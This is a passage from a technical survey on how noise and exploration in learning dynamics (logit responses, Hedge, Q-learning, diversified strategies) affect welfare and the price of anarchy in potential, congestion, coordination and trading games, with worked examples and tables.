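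At a logit equilibrium with n actions per player, no player can gain more than τ ln n by switching to a fixed action, so the equilibrium is a (τ ln n)-CCE. The largest possible gain is gτ, where g solves g·e^g = (n − 1)/e. This is 0.28τ for two actions and 1.10τ for ten, less than half of τ ln n in both cases. The gain reaches this size when one action is better than each of the others by (1 + g)τ.

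For k players in a smooth game, adding up these errors gives

expected social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + kτ ln n/(1 − μ).

With ten players, ten actions each and μ = 1/3, noise adds at most 0.35 to the bound at τ = 0.01 and 3.5 at τ = 0.1. For payoffs, *Distributed control and game design* (2019) states the corresponding lower limit on welfare at any CCE, and noise reduces that limit by at most kτ ln n/(1 + μ). Hedge's welfare bound was U-shaped in the noise level, but this one only gets worse as noise increases, because the other players' strategies do not change at equilibrium and so there are no changes to overreact to.

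### Mistakes that help and mistakes that harm

The bound treats every mistake as a possible loss of welfare, but some mistakes benefit other players. In both the helping game and the temptation game, one action pays a player δ more than the other, whatever the other player does. The logit equilibrium is therefore unique, and each player chooses the worse action with probability

m = 1/(1 + exp(δ/τ)).

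Welfare is 2(1 + δ)(1 − m) in the helping game and 2δ + 2(1 − δ)m in the temptation game. The table shows the results for δ = 0.01, along with the smoothness guarantee for the helping game when each player's regret is at most τ ln 2.

| Temperature τ | Chance of the worse action | Welfare, helping game | Guarantee, helping game | Welfare, temptation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 2.02 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
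| 0.01 | 27% | 1.48 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 1.06 | none | 0.96 |

At still higher temperatures, welfare in both games approaches 1.01, its value when everyone chooses at random. Players make mistakes at the same rate in both games, and each mistake lowers their own payoff by 0.01. But a mistake lowers the other player's payoff by 1 in the helping game and raises it by 1 in the temptation game. In these games, more noise raises welfare exactly when a mistake raises the other player's payoff by more than it lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

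Logit players make most of their mistakes when their own stakes are small. If δ were 0.5 instead of 0.01, they would choose the worse action only 0.7% of the time at τ = 0.1. The formula for m does not include the effect on others, so even a low temperature can change welfare greatly.

Many games have more than one logit equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same letter, A or B, and 0 otherwise. When τ is 0.5 or higher, the only logit equilibrium is for both to choose each letter half the time, with a welfare of 1. At τ = 0.2 there are two more, one where each player chooses A 99.3% of the time and one where each chooses B 99.3% of the time, both with a welfare of 1.97. The temperature alone does not determine which of the three the players reach.

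### One player revises at a time

Logit dynamics remove this ambiguity by specifying who moves when. In each round, one randomly chosen player out of k sees the others' current actions and draws a new action by logit response. Everyone else repeats their last action. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) point out in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* that any outcome can lead to any other within k rounds. The outcome probabilities therefore converge to a single stationary distribution, wherever play starts.

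In a potential game, this distribution has a simple formula. Suppose outcomes s and s′ differ only in player i's action. To move from s to s′, chance must pick player i, who must then draw the new action:

P(s → s′) = (1/k) · exp(Πᵢ(s′)/τ) / D.

Here D adds up exp(payoff/τ) over all of player i's actions. It depends only on what the others are doing, so it is the same for the move back from s′ to s. Dividing the two probabilities gives

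P(s → s′) / P(s′ → s) = exp((Πᵢ(s′) − Πᵢ(s))/τ) = exp((Φ(s′) − Φ(s))/τ),

because Φ records every player's gain from changing action. Now let

π(s) = exp(Φ(s)/τ) / Σ_r exp(Φ(r)/τ).

Then π(s)·P(s → s′) = π(s′)·P(s′ → s). The players move between each pair of outcomes equally often in both directions, so π is the stationary distribution, called the Gibbs distribution. When Φ records costs instead of payoffs, the exponent is −Φ/τ.

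Under the Gibbs distribution, each player's action is a logit response to the others' current actions. Even a player who could see those actions and best-respond to them would gain at most τ ln n on average. The distribution is therefore also a (τ ln n)-CCE, so the smoothness bound above applies even though the players' actions are usually correlated.

### The best potential and the best welfare

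Low noise concentrates play on the outcomes with the best potential. The Gibbs distribution is what a single logit player would produce when choosing among all nᵏ outcomes, with Φ as the payoff. The entropy argument therefore gives

expected potential ≥ highest potential − kτ ln n.

The potential Φ describes the players' incentives and may be a poor guide to welfare. In the helping game, Φ is δ times the number of players who choose A, and in the temptation game it is δ times the number who choose B. The two games have the same potential and logit dynamics apart from the names of the actions. At low noise, players settle on the outcome with the highest welfare in the helping game and the lowest in the temptation game.

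The best potential does limit the loss in affine congestion games, where the social cost is always between one and two times the potential. This gives

E[C] ≤ 2E[Φ] ≤ 2·min Φ + 2kτ ln n ≤ 2·C(s*) + 2kτ ln n.

At low noise, the long-run cost is therefore at most about twice the optimum, compared with 5/2 times for an arbitrary CCE. The error from noise is slightly larger than the 1.5kτ ln n in the smoothness bound.

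Asadpour and Saberi (2009), in *On the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria in Congestion Games*, proposed restricting the price of anarchy to outcomes with the best potential. Mamageishvili and Penna (2015), in *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria*, derived bounds on this ratio for players who each place a job on one of several identical machines. The social cost is the load of the busiest machine, and the potential is the sum of the squared loads.

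For example, six jobs have weights 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4.5, and there are three machines. The best assignment puts the heaviest job alone, the three lightest together and the other two together, so the busiest machine has a load of 6. If one of the lightest jobs joins the heaviest and each of the other two joins a job of weight 3, the loads are 6.5, 5 and 5. Both assignments have a potential of 92.25, the lowest possible. There are 42 ways to reach this potential, and 36 of them have the higher load, so players with very little noise have a busiest load of 6.5 in six rounds out of seven. (This assumes that a player's cost is the job's weight times the load, which makes half the sum of squares an exact potential.)

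With more machines, the ratio in examples of this kind rises from 13/12 towards 7/6. Mamageishvili and Penna prove that the ratio never exceeds 4/3. If the optimum were 1 and some machine had a load above 4/3, minimizing the potential would require every machine to hold either one very large job or two fairly large ones, and these jobs could not all fit into the optimal assignment. The worst pure equilibrium, by contrast, approaches twice the optimum as machines are added, while the best is always optimal.

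### How long a good outcome takes

Low noise also slows the players down, because they rarely make the mistakes needed to leave a poor equilibrium. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, bound the number of rounds after which the expected potential is within ε of the best in any potential game with at least four actions per player. If the gap between the best and second-best potential is fixed, the bound grows polynomially in 1/ε, whereas earlier bounds for narrower classes of games grew exponentially.

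However, the limit on the number of rounds is proportional to e^(4β). In a game with two players, four actions each, potentials between 0 and 1, a single best outcome and a gap of 0.5, the theorem requires β ≈ 12.7 and about 10²⁶ rounds for ε = 0.1. The players may need far fewer rounds, and Maddux and colleagues leave open how close the limit is to the number actually needed.

The time limit also grows exponentially with the number of players. A polynomial limit for every potential game would imply P = NP, since finding the best potential is NP-hard in general. If the players are interchangeable and the number of actions is fixed, the limit grows only polynomially. The theorem still holds when players compare their current action with just one randomly chosen alternative, and the limit is then only eight times as long.

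Auletta and colleagues calculate long-run welfare and the mixing time for several small games. The mixing time is the number of rounds after which, from any starting point, the probability of every event is within 1/4 of its long-run value.

| Game | Long-run welfare | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | below a constant for all β |
| Three-player congestion game | −(6 + 39e^(−4β) + 63e^(−6β)) / (1 + 3e^(−4β) + 4e^(−6β)) | below a constant for all β |
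| Stag hunt | 2(3e^(3β) + 4e^β + 3) / (e^(3β) + e^β + 2) | proportional to e^β |
| OR game, k players | −k(2ᵏ − 1) / (e^β + 2ᵏ − 1) | at least proportional to 2ᵏ when β > ln(2ᵏ − 1) |
| XOR game, k players | −k / (1 + e^β) | between about e^β and k³e^β |

Matching pennies is the only one of these games without a potential function. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so noise has no effect on welfare.

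The congestion game from the earlier example has three players and six resources. Its worst equilibrium has a cost of 15, and its optimum has a cost of 6. Players who choose uniformly at random have an average cost of 13.5, which is lower than at the worst equilibrium. The average cost falls to 6.45 at β = 1 and 6.01 at β = 2. Since each player who revises chooses the better option with probability at least 1/2, the proof by Auletta and colleagues implies a mixing time of at most 150 rounds at any temperature.

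Hedge players could spend tens of thousands of rounds near this worst equilibrium. Logit players leave it at once because they are indifferent between their two options there and so choose at random. This speed depends on the exact tie. If a player's better option cost 1 more, the bad equilibrium would be strict, and at β = 10 it would take about 22,000 rounds on average for anyone to leave.

In the stag hunt, an instance of the paper's coordination games, two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hare always gives a payoff of 3, while stag gives 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. The stag equilibrium has the highest welfare, 8, but the hare equilibrium has the best potential, because a hunter who deviates alone loses 3 at the hare equilibrium and only 1 at the stag equilibrium. Long-run welfare is 5 when choices are random, peaks at about 6.03 near β = 1.5 and then falls towards 6 as β increases.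 Slow convergence can be an advantage here, because hunters who start with stag at β = 10 take about 44,000 rounds on average to reach the hare equilibrium, and welfare is nearly always 8 until then.

The OR game shows the opposite problem. Each of k players chooses 0 or 1, and everyone gets −1 unless all choose 0, in which case everyone gets 0. If at least two players choose 1, nobody can change the result alone, so the players move at random among up to 2ᵏ outcomes until they come close to the good one. With ten players, long-run welfare is −9.9 at β = 2.3, −5 at β = 6.9 and −0.4 at β = 10. Auletta and colleagues prove that the mixing time is polynomial in k when β is at most a constant times ln k, but in large games welfare at those noise levels is almost as low as it can be. Reducing the noise enough to make the good outcome likely raises the mixing time to at least the order of 2ᵏ.

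In the XOR game, every player gets −1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and 0 otherwise. All the pure equilibria have the optimal welfare of 0, and noise can only reduce it. The first player to revise makes the number even with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), which is also the long-run probability that it is even. Expected welfare therefore reaches its long-run value after one round. The mixing time grows exponentially with β and greatly overstates the wait for good welfare, because it also reflects how long the players may take to visit all the equally good equilibria.

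Auletta and colleagues also consider anti-coordination games, in which players prefer to choose different actions. They state that noise always makes long-run welfare worse than at a Nash equilibrium, but gives both players the same expected payoff. The first claim fails for the pure equilibria of Chicken, so it needs an extra condition. Those equilibria have a total payoff of 9, while logit dynamics give 9.11 at τ = 0.5 because the players sometimes both yield, for a total of 12. The logit payoff is still below the mixed equilibrium's 9.33.

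### Several players revise at once

The Gibbs formula depends on players taking turns. In *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) study what happens when every player revises their action in every round, responding to the others' previous actions.

For two-player potential games, their results imply that when both players revise together, each uses each action as often in the long run as when they take turns, but their actions in any round are independent. Welfare in the helping and temptation games depends only on how many players choose each action, so every welfare figure in the earlier table stays the same. The loss can be large in games where players need to coordinate. If two players each get 1 for choosing the same letter, welfare at low noise is almost 2 when they take turns. When they revise together, they match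 only half the time, so welfare is 1 at every temperature. In Chicken at low noise, revising together lowers the total payoff from 9 to 7.5.

The average number of players who choose each action is also unchanged in some larger games. This holds if each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player potential games, and the players can be split into two groups so that no two players in the same group play each other. Three players who all play each other cannot be split this way.

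Suppose three players each choose between two machines, and each player's cost is the number of players on their machine. The optimum is a 2–1 split, with a social cost of 5. If all three share a machine, the social cost is 9. When all players revise at once after a 2–1 split, the two who share a machine are indifferent between staying and moving, so by chance they may both join the third. All three then see an empty machine and move there together, and they keep moving back and forth until someone makes a mistake.

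| Temperature τ | Social cost, one player revises | Social cost, all revise |
|---|---|---|
| very high | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.17 | 6.77 |
| 0.5 | 5.02 | 8.30 |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 9.00 |

Less noise improves the outcome when players take turns revising their choices and worsens it when they all revise at once. In the second case, the players resemble the drivers who overshoot with Hedge, except that these players respond only to the latest round.

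Real players probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each player revises with probability r in each round, independently of the others. When three players are on the same machine, sometimes only one or two of them move, which restores the 2–1 split. As the noise vanishes, the long-run social cost approaches 5 + 4r/(12 − 11r), which is 5.04 for r = 0.1, 5.31 for r = 0.5 and 6.71 for r = 0.9.

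Researchers call an outcome stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays positive as the noise vanishes, and one can compute the price of anarchy and the price of stability (the best equilibrium's cost divided by the optimal cost) over these outcomes alone. In this game both ratios are 1 when players take turns, since only the 2–1 splits are stable. When all players revise in every round, both are 9/5. For any r strictly between 0 and 1, all outcomes are stable, so the restricted price of anarchy is 9/5 and the restricted price of stability is 1. The ratios are therefore the same for r = 0.1 and r = 0.9, although all the players share one machine in less than 1% of rounds when r = 0.1 and in 43% when r = 0.9.

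## When added randomness raises welfare

In the temptation game, noise raises welfare because each mistake helps the other player more than it hurts the one who makes it. Noise can also change how other players respond, or move play from one equilibrium to another. Most of the learners in this section keep some regret as long as they stay random, so their play is an ε-CCE only for an ε that does not shrink with time.

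### Players who must spread their choices

*Diversified Strategies for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Multiagent Systems* (Balcan, Blum and Chen, 2018) studies players who may not put too much probability on any one action. An investor might accept this rule to limit losses if one investment is a fraud. With n actions, a mixed strategy is diversified at level d if no action has a probability above 1/(dn). (The paper uses ε for d.) At d = 1/n there is no restriction, and at d = 1 the player must choose uniformly at random. With ten actions and d = 0.4, no action may have a probability above 25%.

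The diversified price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium in diversified strategies divided by the lowest cost that diversified strategies can achieve. Balcan and colleagues prove that in a (λ, μ)-smooth game this ratio is at most λ/(1 − μ) at every level d. The usual smoothness proof still works because each player's part of the best diversified outcome is diversified, so the player may switch to it.

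Learners approach the same bound. If each of k players has an average regret of at most Δ compared with any fixed diversified strategy, then

average social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · (lowest diversified cost) + kΔ/(1 − μ).

A modified Hedge keeps Δ small by replacing the probabilities after each update with the closest diversified ones in relative entropy. For costs between 0 and 1, this gives Δ ≤ 2√(ln(1/d)/T). With ten actions, d = 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.019, compared with 0.030 from the same formula without the restriction. These learners have vanishing regret against diversified strategies, but their regret against always playing a single action may stay large. If it does, their play is not an ε-CCE of the original game with small ε.

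The theorems do not show that diversification lowers costs, so Balcan and colleagues use Braess's paradox to show that it can. Many drivers travel from s to t through a or b. The roads from s to a and from b to t each have a cost equal to the fraction of drivers who use them, and the roads from a to t and from s to b always have cost 1. A shortcut from a to b has cost 0. At equilibrium, everyone takes the shortcut and each driver's total cost is 2. At the optimum, half the drivers go through a and half through b, nobody takes the shortcut, and each driver's total cost is 1.5.

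Suppose no driver may choose any route with probability above p. The shortcut route never costs more than the others, so each driver takes it with probability p and splits the remaining probability equally among the other routes. The average cost is then 3/2 + p²/2. A driver who always took the shortcut would have cost 1 + p, so ordinary regret is (1 − p)²/2.

| Highest probability allowed, p | Average cost per driver | Ordinary regret |
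|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.91 | 0.005 |
| 67% | 1.72 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 1.63 | 0.125 |
| 33% | 1.56 | 0.222 |

The first drivers to leave the shortcut lose almost nothing, because all three routes cost 2 at equilibrium, but each takes traffic off a road that everyone else uses. Limiting use of the shortcut to 90% saves each driver 0.095 and leaves a regret of only 0.005. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, Balcan and colleagues found that full diversification reduced the average cost from 2 to about 1.55.

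In another of their examples, restricting one player helps that player by changing the opponent's best response. The first player chooses top or bottom, and the second chooses left or right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The first player always does better with top, so the second chooses left and both get 1. If the first player has to choose each row half the time, the second does better with right, and average payoffs rise to 2 for the first player and 1.5 for the second. The first player now has a regret of 1, because always choosing top against right would give them 3, so they would leave this outcome if the restriction were lifted.

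### A better ratio can hide a higher cost

Diversification can also raise both the cost and the price of anarchy. In a counterexample from Balcan and colleagues, each player chooses among four resources. The first costs each user 1 and the second 5. Each of the other two has a total cost of 6, which its users share. The table applies their formulas to 100 players. A player who splits their choice equally between two resources counts as half a user of each.

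| Restriction | Cost of the worst equilibrium | Lowest cost allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6 | 16.7 |
| At most half on any resource | 300 | 12 | 25 |
| Uniform choice | 162 | 162 | 1 |

Unrestricted players may all get stuck on the first resource, and players who must use two may get stuck on the first and second. Requiring a uniform choice gives a perfect ratio of 1, but only because players have nothing left to choose. The cost is still higher than at the worst unrestricted equilibrium.

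Added randomness can improve the price of anarchy solely by worsening the benchmark, which is the best allowed outcome. In a game where players on a network try to match their neighbours' colour, the price of anarchy can grow with the square of the number of players. If everyone has to randomise by a fixed minimum amount, the ratio stays bounded because even the best allowed outcome has many mismatches.

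The benchmark need not worsen much in typical games. Balcan and colleagues consider games where each player can choose among a few resources drawn at random, and a resource's cost equals its number of users. They show that uniform choices raise the expected optimal cost by at most a constant factor. With 100 players and 100 resources, uniform choices cost 199 on average, and no assignment can cost less than 100.

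### Agents who cannot see each other

A little noise can greatly improve the outcome when some agents lack information. Seaton and Brown (2021), in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, study agents who each select one resource. Welfare is the total value of the resources that at least one agent selects. A normal agent's payoff is what its choice adds to welfare. Compromised agents cannot observe anyone else, so they value each resource in full, as if they were alone.

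In the simulated game, every agent can select a shared resource of value 1. Each of k compromised agents can also select its own resource, worth 1 − D/k, where D is the smallest total increase in resource values that would make some equilibrium optimal. The one normal agent can select only the shared resource. If D is positive, every compromised agent prefers the shared resource, so welfare is 1 out of a possible 1 + k − D. Seaton and Brown prove that coverage games with k compromised agents always achieve at least the smaller of 1/2 and 1/(1 + k − D) of the optimal welfare.

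The simulations ran logit dynamics with one agent revising at a time, for 200,000 steps at each temperature from about 0.005 to 200. Each agent also had three worthless options, so that too much noise would lower welfare. With D = 1, welfare was 0.0909 of the optimum at low temperatures, rose to 0.456 at the best temperature, and fell at higher ones.

The low-temperature result suggests 11 compromised agents, since 1/11 is 0.0909. We can check the rest of the curve because these agents ignore each other and their long-run choices are independent logit responses. The calculated welfare is 0.35 of the optimum at τ = 0.1, peaks at 0.455 near τ = 0.3, and falls to 0.37 at τ = 1 and 0.27 when choices are completely random. Complete randomness therefore still gives higher welfare than almost no noise here, but with 20 worthless options per agent it would give lower welfare, at 0.08.

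Randomness raises welfare here for the same reason as in the temptation game. A compromised agent that moves to its own resource loses 1/11 by its own estimate, but adds 10/11 to welfare if another agent covers the shared resource. At τ = 0.3, each compromised agent's regret is about 0.09 per step, and it never vanishes because the temperature is fixed.

The theoretical guarantee is weakest at D = 0, where the agents are indifferent between the two resources. Any noise then makes them split evenly, so with ten compromised agents, welfare at low temperatures is about 0.55 of the optimum, compared with a worst case of 1/11. For ten compromised agents, Seaton and Brown found that a temperature of 0.55 gave the best overall results across values of D from 0 to 9. A designer could therefore choose a useful temperature without knowing D, as long as the number of worthless options is similar.

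### Raising and then lowering exploration

Noise can have a lasting effect even if it is temporary. In Q-learning, a method that researchers also use to model pricing algorithms, a player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and gradually forgets old results. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study a smooth version in which players choose by logit response to these estimates. If x is the probability of the first of two actions, then

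rate of change of ln(x/(1 − x)) = β × (payoff advantage of the first action) − α·ln(x/(1 − x)).

The exploration rate, α/β, acts as the temperature τ. The mixed-strategy rest points are exactly the logit equilibria, and in potential games play always converges to a set of them.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that total regret stays bounded if each player's payoff includes a bonus of τ times the entropy of their choices. If regret is measured without the bonus, average regret can stay above zero, for example at a logit equilibrium, unless exploration falls to zero over time.

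Their proof that exploration can cause unlimited gains or losses uses two games that differ in a single payoff. In this version, both players face the same payoffs, and w is either 0 or 1.5.

| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | w |
| B | 9 | 2 |

In both games, (A, A) is an equilibrium with welfare 20 and (B, B) is an equilibrium with welfare 4. Suppose w = 0 and the players start at (A, A). With equal exploration rates, a logit equilibrium satisfies

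τ·ln(x/(1 − x)) = 3x − 2,

where x is each player's probability of choosing A. As τ rises slowly from zero, x falls gradually to about 0.88. At τ ≈ 0.32 the equilibrium near A disappears, and x drops below 1%. When τ returns to zero, the players stay at B, because the equilibrium near B exists at every temperature. Temporary exploration has cut welfare from 20 to 4.

With w = 1.5 the effect reverses. Players who start at (B, B) leave it once τ passes about 0.16 and end at (A, A) after exploration stops, so welfare rises from 4 to 20. This dependence on past noise levels is called hysteresis. Raising the payoffs of 10 and 9 by the same amount changes neither threshold, so the gain or loss has no upper limit.

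The outcome depends on which action does better against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin. When w = 0, the average payoff against such an opponent is 5 for A and 5.5 for B. When w = 1.5, A's average payoff is 5.75. Exploration selects the risk-dominant equilibrium here, which in these symmetric games also has the highest potential. As the stag hunt showed, that equilibrium need not have the higher welfare.

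In games like these, enough exploration by just one player can cause the change. If the players prefer different equilibria, the outcome can depend on how much each explores and when. Leonardos and Piliouras also tested a two-player potential game with ten actions each and a maximum potential of 10. They started from 100 points, one near each pair of actions, and raised and then lowered exploration. Every run ended at the maximum, but when the second player explored less, every run ended at a potential of 9.561, including those that started near the maximum.

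Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, propose using hysteresis deliberately. In their example, two players get 10 and 2 if both choose A, 5 and 4 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The first player's temperature is 1 and the second's is 2. The players start near the outcome where both choose B, with a total payoff of about 7.5. Raising the first player's temperature above about 1.5 and returning it to 1 leaves that player choosing A 99.7% of the time and brings the total payoff to about 8.7.

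A tax could have the same effect. A flat tax of 34% reduces every payoff difference by 34%, which is equivalent to raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.5. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes a case where slowly changing tax rates and then restoring them leaves both players with higher expected payoffs.

If the final temperature is zero, the players end at an exact equilibrium and their average regret vanishes. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the temperatures stay positive, so some regret remains. They describe a second method, which keeps exploration at a level where welfare is higher than at the best Nash equilibrium. The temptation game is a simple case of this, and the benefit lasts only as long as the noise does.

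### When steady exploration lowers welfare

Exploration can also stop players from cycling, which may lower welfare. In *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) prove that smooth Q-learning converges to a single logit equilibrium in any game with N players if every player's exploration rate exceeds δ(N − 1). Here δ is the most that one player can change another player's payoff from any given action.

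In one game, three players sit in a ring and each wants to differ from the previous player. In the simplest version, a player gets 1 for differing and 0 otherwise, so welfare is 2 unless all three match, when it is 0. At equilibrium each player chooses by tossing a fair coin, and average welfare is 1.5. If the exploration rate is below 0.25, small deviations from this equilibrium grow into a cycle in which all three match less often, so average welfare is above 1.5. Above 0.25, the deviations die out and welfare returns to 1.5. The theorem's condition, an exploration rate above 2, is much stricter than necessary here.

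Hussain and colleagues simulated 35 random games with five actions and either five or seven players. Average welfare generally fell as exploration increased, though not in every game. They also prove that welfare under cycling is at least as high as at equilibrium when the learners have vanishing regret, their average strategies converge to the equilibrium, and each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games. A player with no regret earns at least what their own average strategy would have earned, and summing over the players gives at least the equilibrium welfare. In these cases, the better outcome has less noise and a smaller ε.

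### Cooperation in a changing environment

Exploration can help players escape mutual defection when their actions affect future payoffs. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma with two states. In the prosperous state, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. If either player defects, the environment becomes degraded and both get nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. Players discount future payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per round.

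The players use actor–critic learning, in which one part of the algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action and another shifts probability towards the better one. An entropy bonus with weight τ keeps the choices random. At equilibrium, each player chooses by logit response to the long-run values. If both cooperate with probability x in the prosperous state, cooperation has a long-run advantage of

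−1 + 0.9x(V₁ − V₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of being in the prosperous and degraded states. Cooperation costs 1 now, but it preserves the prosperous state if the other player also cooperates. Solving for x at the four exploration levels that Geng and colleagues plot gives the following results.

| Exploration τ | Stable levels of cooperation | Total payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100% | 0.05 or 8.0 |
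| 1.5 | nearly 100% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100% | 0.26 or 7.9 |
| 5.5 | 51% | 0.25 |

At τ = 0.5, about half of all starting points lead to cooperation. The defecting equilibrium disappears at τ ≈ 0.9, and from there up to about 2, every starting point with some randomness leads to almost full cooperation. With more exploration, a second stable outcome appears in which players choose almost at random, and above about 4.7 it is the only one. Players in this outcome cooperate 51% of the time, but welfare is very low because the environment is degraded about 94% of the time.

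With a fixed τ, regret does not vanish in general. Even at τ = 1.5, where mistakes are extremely rare, play is not an approximate CCE of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, because each player could gain 1 in the current round by defecting. Cooperation lasts because defecting would damage the environment.

Geng and colleagues also show that a little exploration ends chaotic learning in a two-state version of matching pennies. This cannot change social welfare, since the players' payoffs always add up to 1.

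### Exploration among agents who imitate each other

*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents on a network who learn mostly by copying more successful neighbours. Before each game, an agent can signal that it will cooperate. The signal is not binding and does not reduce its payoff. A strategy specifies whether to signal, how to respond to a signal, and how to respond to silence, so there are eight strategies. Six of them carry a payoff deduction for reasoning. The two exceptions are always signalling and cooperating, and always staying silent and defecting.

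When an agent updates, it picks a random strategy with probability μ. Otherwise it compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and is more likely to copy a neighbour who did better. Song and colleagues ran the simulation for 30,000 steps, with an average of one update per agent per step, and averaged cooperation over the last 5,000. They varied μ from 0.00001 to about 0.18.

On lattices, small-world networks and random networks with about four neighbours per agent, cooperation peaked near μ = 0.001, which is about two or three random changes of strategy per step in the whole population. As μ increased further, cooperation declined, then rose towards 50% as behaviour became random.

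The peak comes from a cycle. Agents who cooperate only with those who signal can invade a population of defectors, and unconditional cooperators then spread among these agents. Silent agents who defect against signallers exploit the unconditional cooperators until defection takes over again. If exploration is too rare, cooperation takes a long time to return. At μ = 0.01 or more, random changes break up groups of cooperators before they can grow.

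The benefit of exploration depends on the network. Exploration barely raised cooperation when every agent could interact with every other. On scale-free networks, where a few agents have many neighbours, cooperation was already high and exploration steadily reduced it. Exploration also had little effect when the temptation to defect or the reasoning cost was high.

The return to 50% cooperation at high exploration overstates the gain in welfare. If mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and reasoning lowers a player's payoff by 0.3, agents who choose strategies at random average 0.5 from the game but lose an average of 0.225 to reasoning, because six of the eight strategies require it. Imitation also does not guarantee vanishing regret, because an agent copies whatever works for a neighbour without checking what a fixed strategy would have earned in its own position. These cooperation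 levels therefore do not describe an ε-CCE with small ε.

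## Welfare measured in simulated trading and pricing

In simulated markets, payoffs are sums of money, so we can add them directly. Few of these simulations vary the learners' noise, and most of those that do report prices instead of total welfare. But in several standard models, a higher price moves money from buyers to sellers without changing the total.

### Two traders and five days

Kearns and Shi simulate two traders who each have to acquire 10 shares of the same stock in five days. A trader may buy or sell up to five shares a day, which allows 3,526 different schedules. The price of a share on a given day is

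(both traders' purchases that day) + κ × (both traders' purchases on earlier days),

where sales count as negative purchases. The first term gives the traders a reason to spread out their purchases and avoid each other. The second is the lasting effect of past trades on the price, and it gives each trader a reason to buy before the other does. The social cost is what the two traders pay in total, and it leaves out whoever sells them the shares.

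In each run, both traders use FTPL for 2,500 rounds, each of which is a complete five-day game. Kearns and Shi ran the simulation 100 times for each of nine values of κ, always with a perturbation size of 50, the square root of the number of rounds. The formula in their convergence result would give about 1,580, so these traders are much less noisy than they would be under that formula.

Average regret levels off after 500 to 1,000 rounds at every κ, far sooner than the theory guarantees. The theoretical bound on regret after 2,500 rounds is about 280 per round, ignoring an unspecified constant, while the lowest possible social cost at κ = 0 is 80. Total regret flattens quickly when κ is small or large but oscillates when κ is near 2. Individual runs are more erratic at large κ.

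Kearns and Shi also measure how far the traders' choices are from being independent. For each pair of schedules that occurs, they take the absolute difference between the pair's frequency and the product of the two schedules' separate frequencies, then add up these differences.

| κ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation measure | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

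They call this the total variation distance, but it omits the usual factor of one half, so it can exceed 1. It also leaves out pairs that never occur. The standard distance is therefore between half the figure in the table and the full figure.

At κ = 0, 0.5 and 1.5, the traders eventually play the same pure Nash equilibrium in every round. At κ = 2, they move among a few schedules, and their choices are close to independent of one another. At higher values of κ, they cycle for longer. At κ = 5 and κ = 10, the schedules they use at the end of a run do not form a pure Nash equilibrium, even where play seems to have settled.

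Social cost rises with κ, but more slowly above κ = 2, where correlation is high. Kearns and Shi take this as preliminary evidence that correlation might improve welfare when lasting price impact dominates.

### Why the cost bends at κ = 2

A theorem in the same paper gives a simpler explanation. It splits each trader's cost into two parts:

cost = (1 − κ/2) × (temporary impact cost) + κ × (averaged lasting impact cost).

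The first part alone would be a potential game. The second is a constant-sum game, because the averaged lasting costs always add up to half the square of the total number of shares, which is 20²/2 = 200. Let Dₜ be the number of shares the two traders buy between them on day t. Adding up both traders' costs gives

social cost = (1 − κ/2) Σₜ Dₜ² + 200κ.

At κ = 2 the first term vanishes and every outcome has a social cost of 400, so neither noise nor correlation can change it.

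At other values of κ, only the sum of squares matters. It ranges from 80, when the traders together buy four shares each day, to 400, when both buy five shares on the same three days, both sell five on a fourth, and neither trades on the fifth. The optimal social cost is therefore 80 + 160κ up to κ = 2 and 400 for any higher κ.

At κ = 0, it is both an equilibrium and optimal for each trader to buy two shares a day. With some lasting impact, the traders buy too early. At κ = 1, for example, it is an equilibrium for both to buy 5, 3, 1, 1 and 0 shares on successive days, at a social cost of 272 compared with an optimum of 240.

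Above κ = 2, the traders have a reason to trade in large blocks. Each trader's cost is linear in their own daily trades except for one term, (1 − κ/2) times the sum of the squares of those trades, which is negative when κ exceeds 2. The best response to any record of the opponent's play is then to buy five shares on each of three days, sell five on one and do nothing on one, in one of 20 possible orders. If both traders use such schedules, the sum of squares is at least 150, so social cost exceeds 400 by at most 125 for each unit of κ above 2. By contrast, if the traders start at the optimum, social cost rises from 80 to 400 between κ = 0 and κ = 2, an average of 160 per unit.

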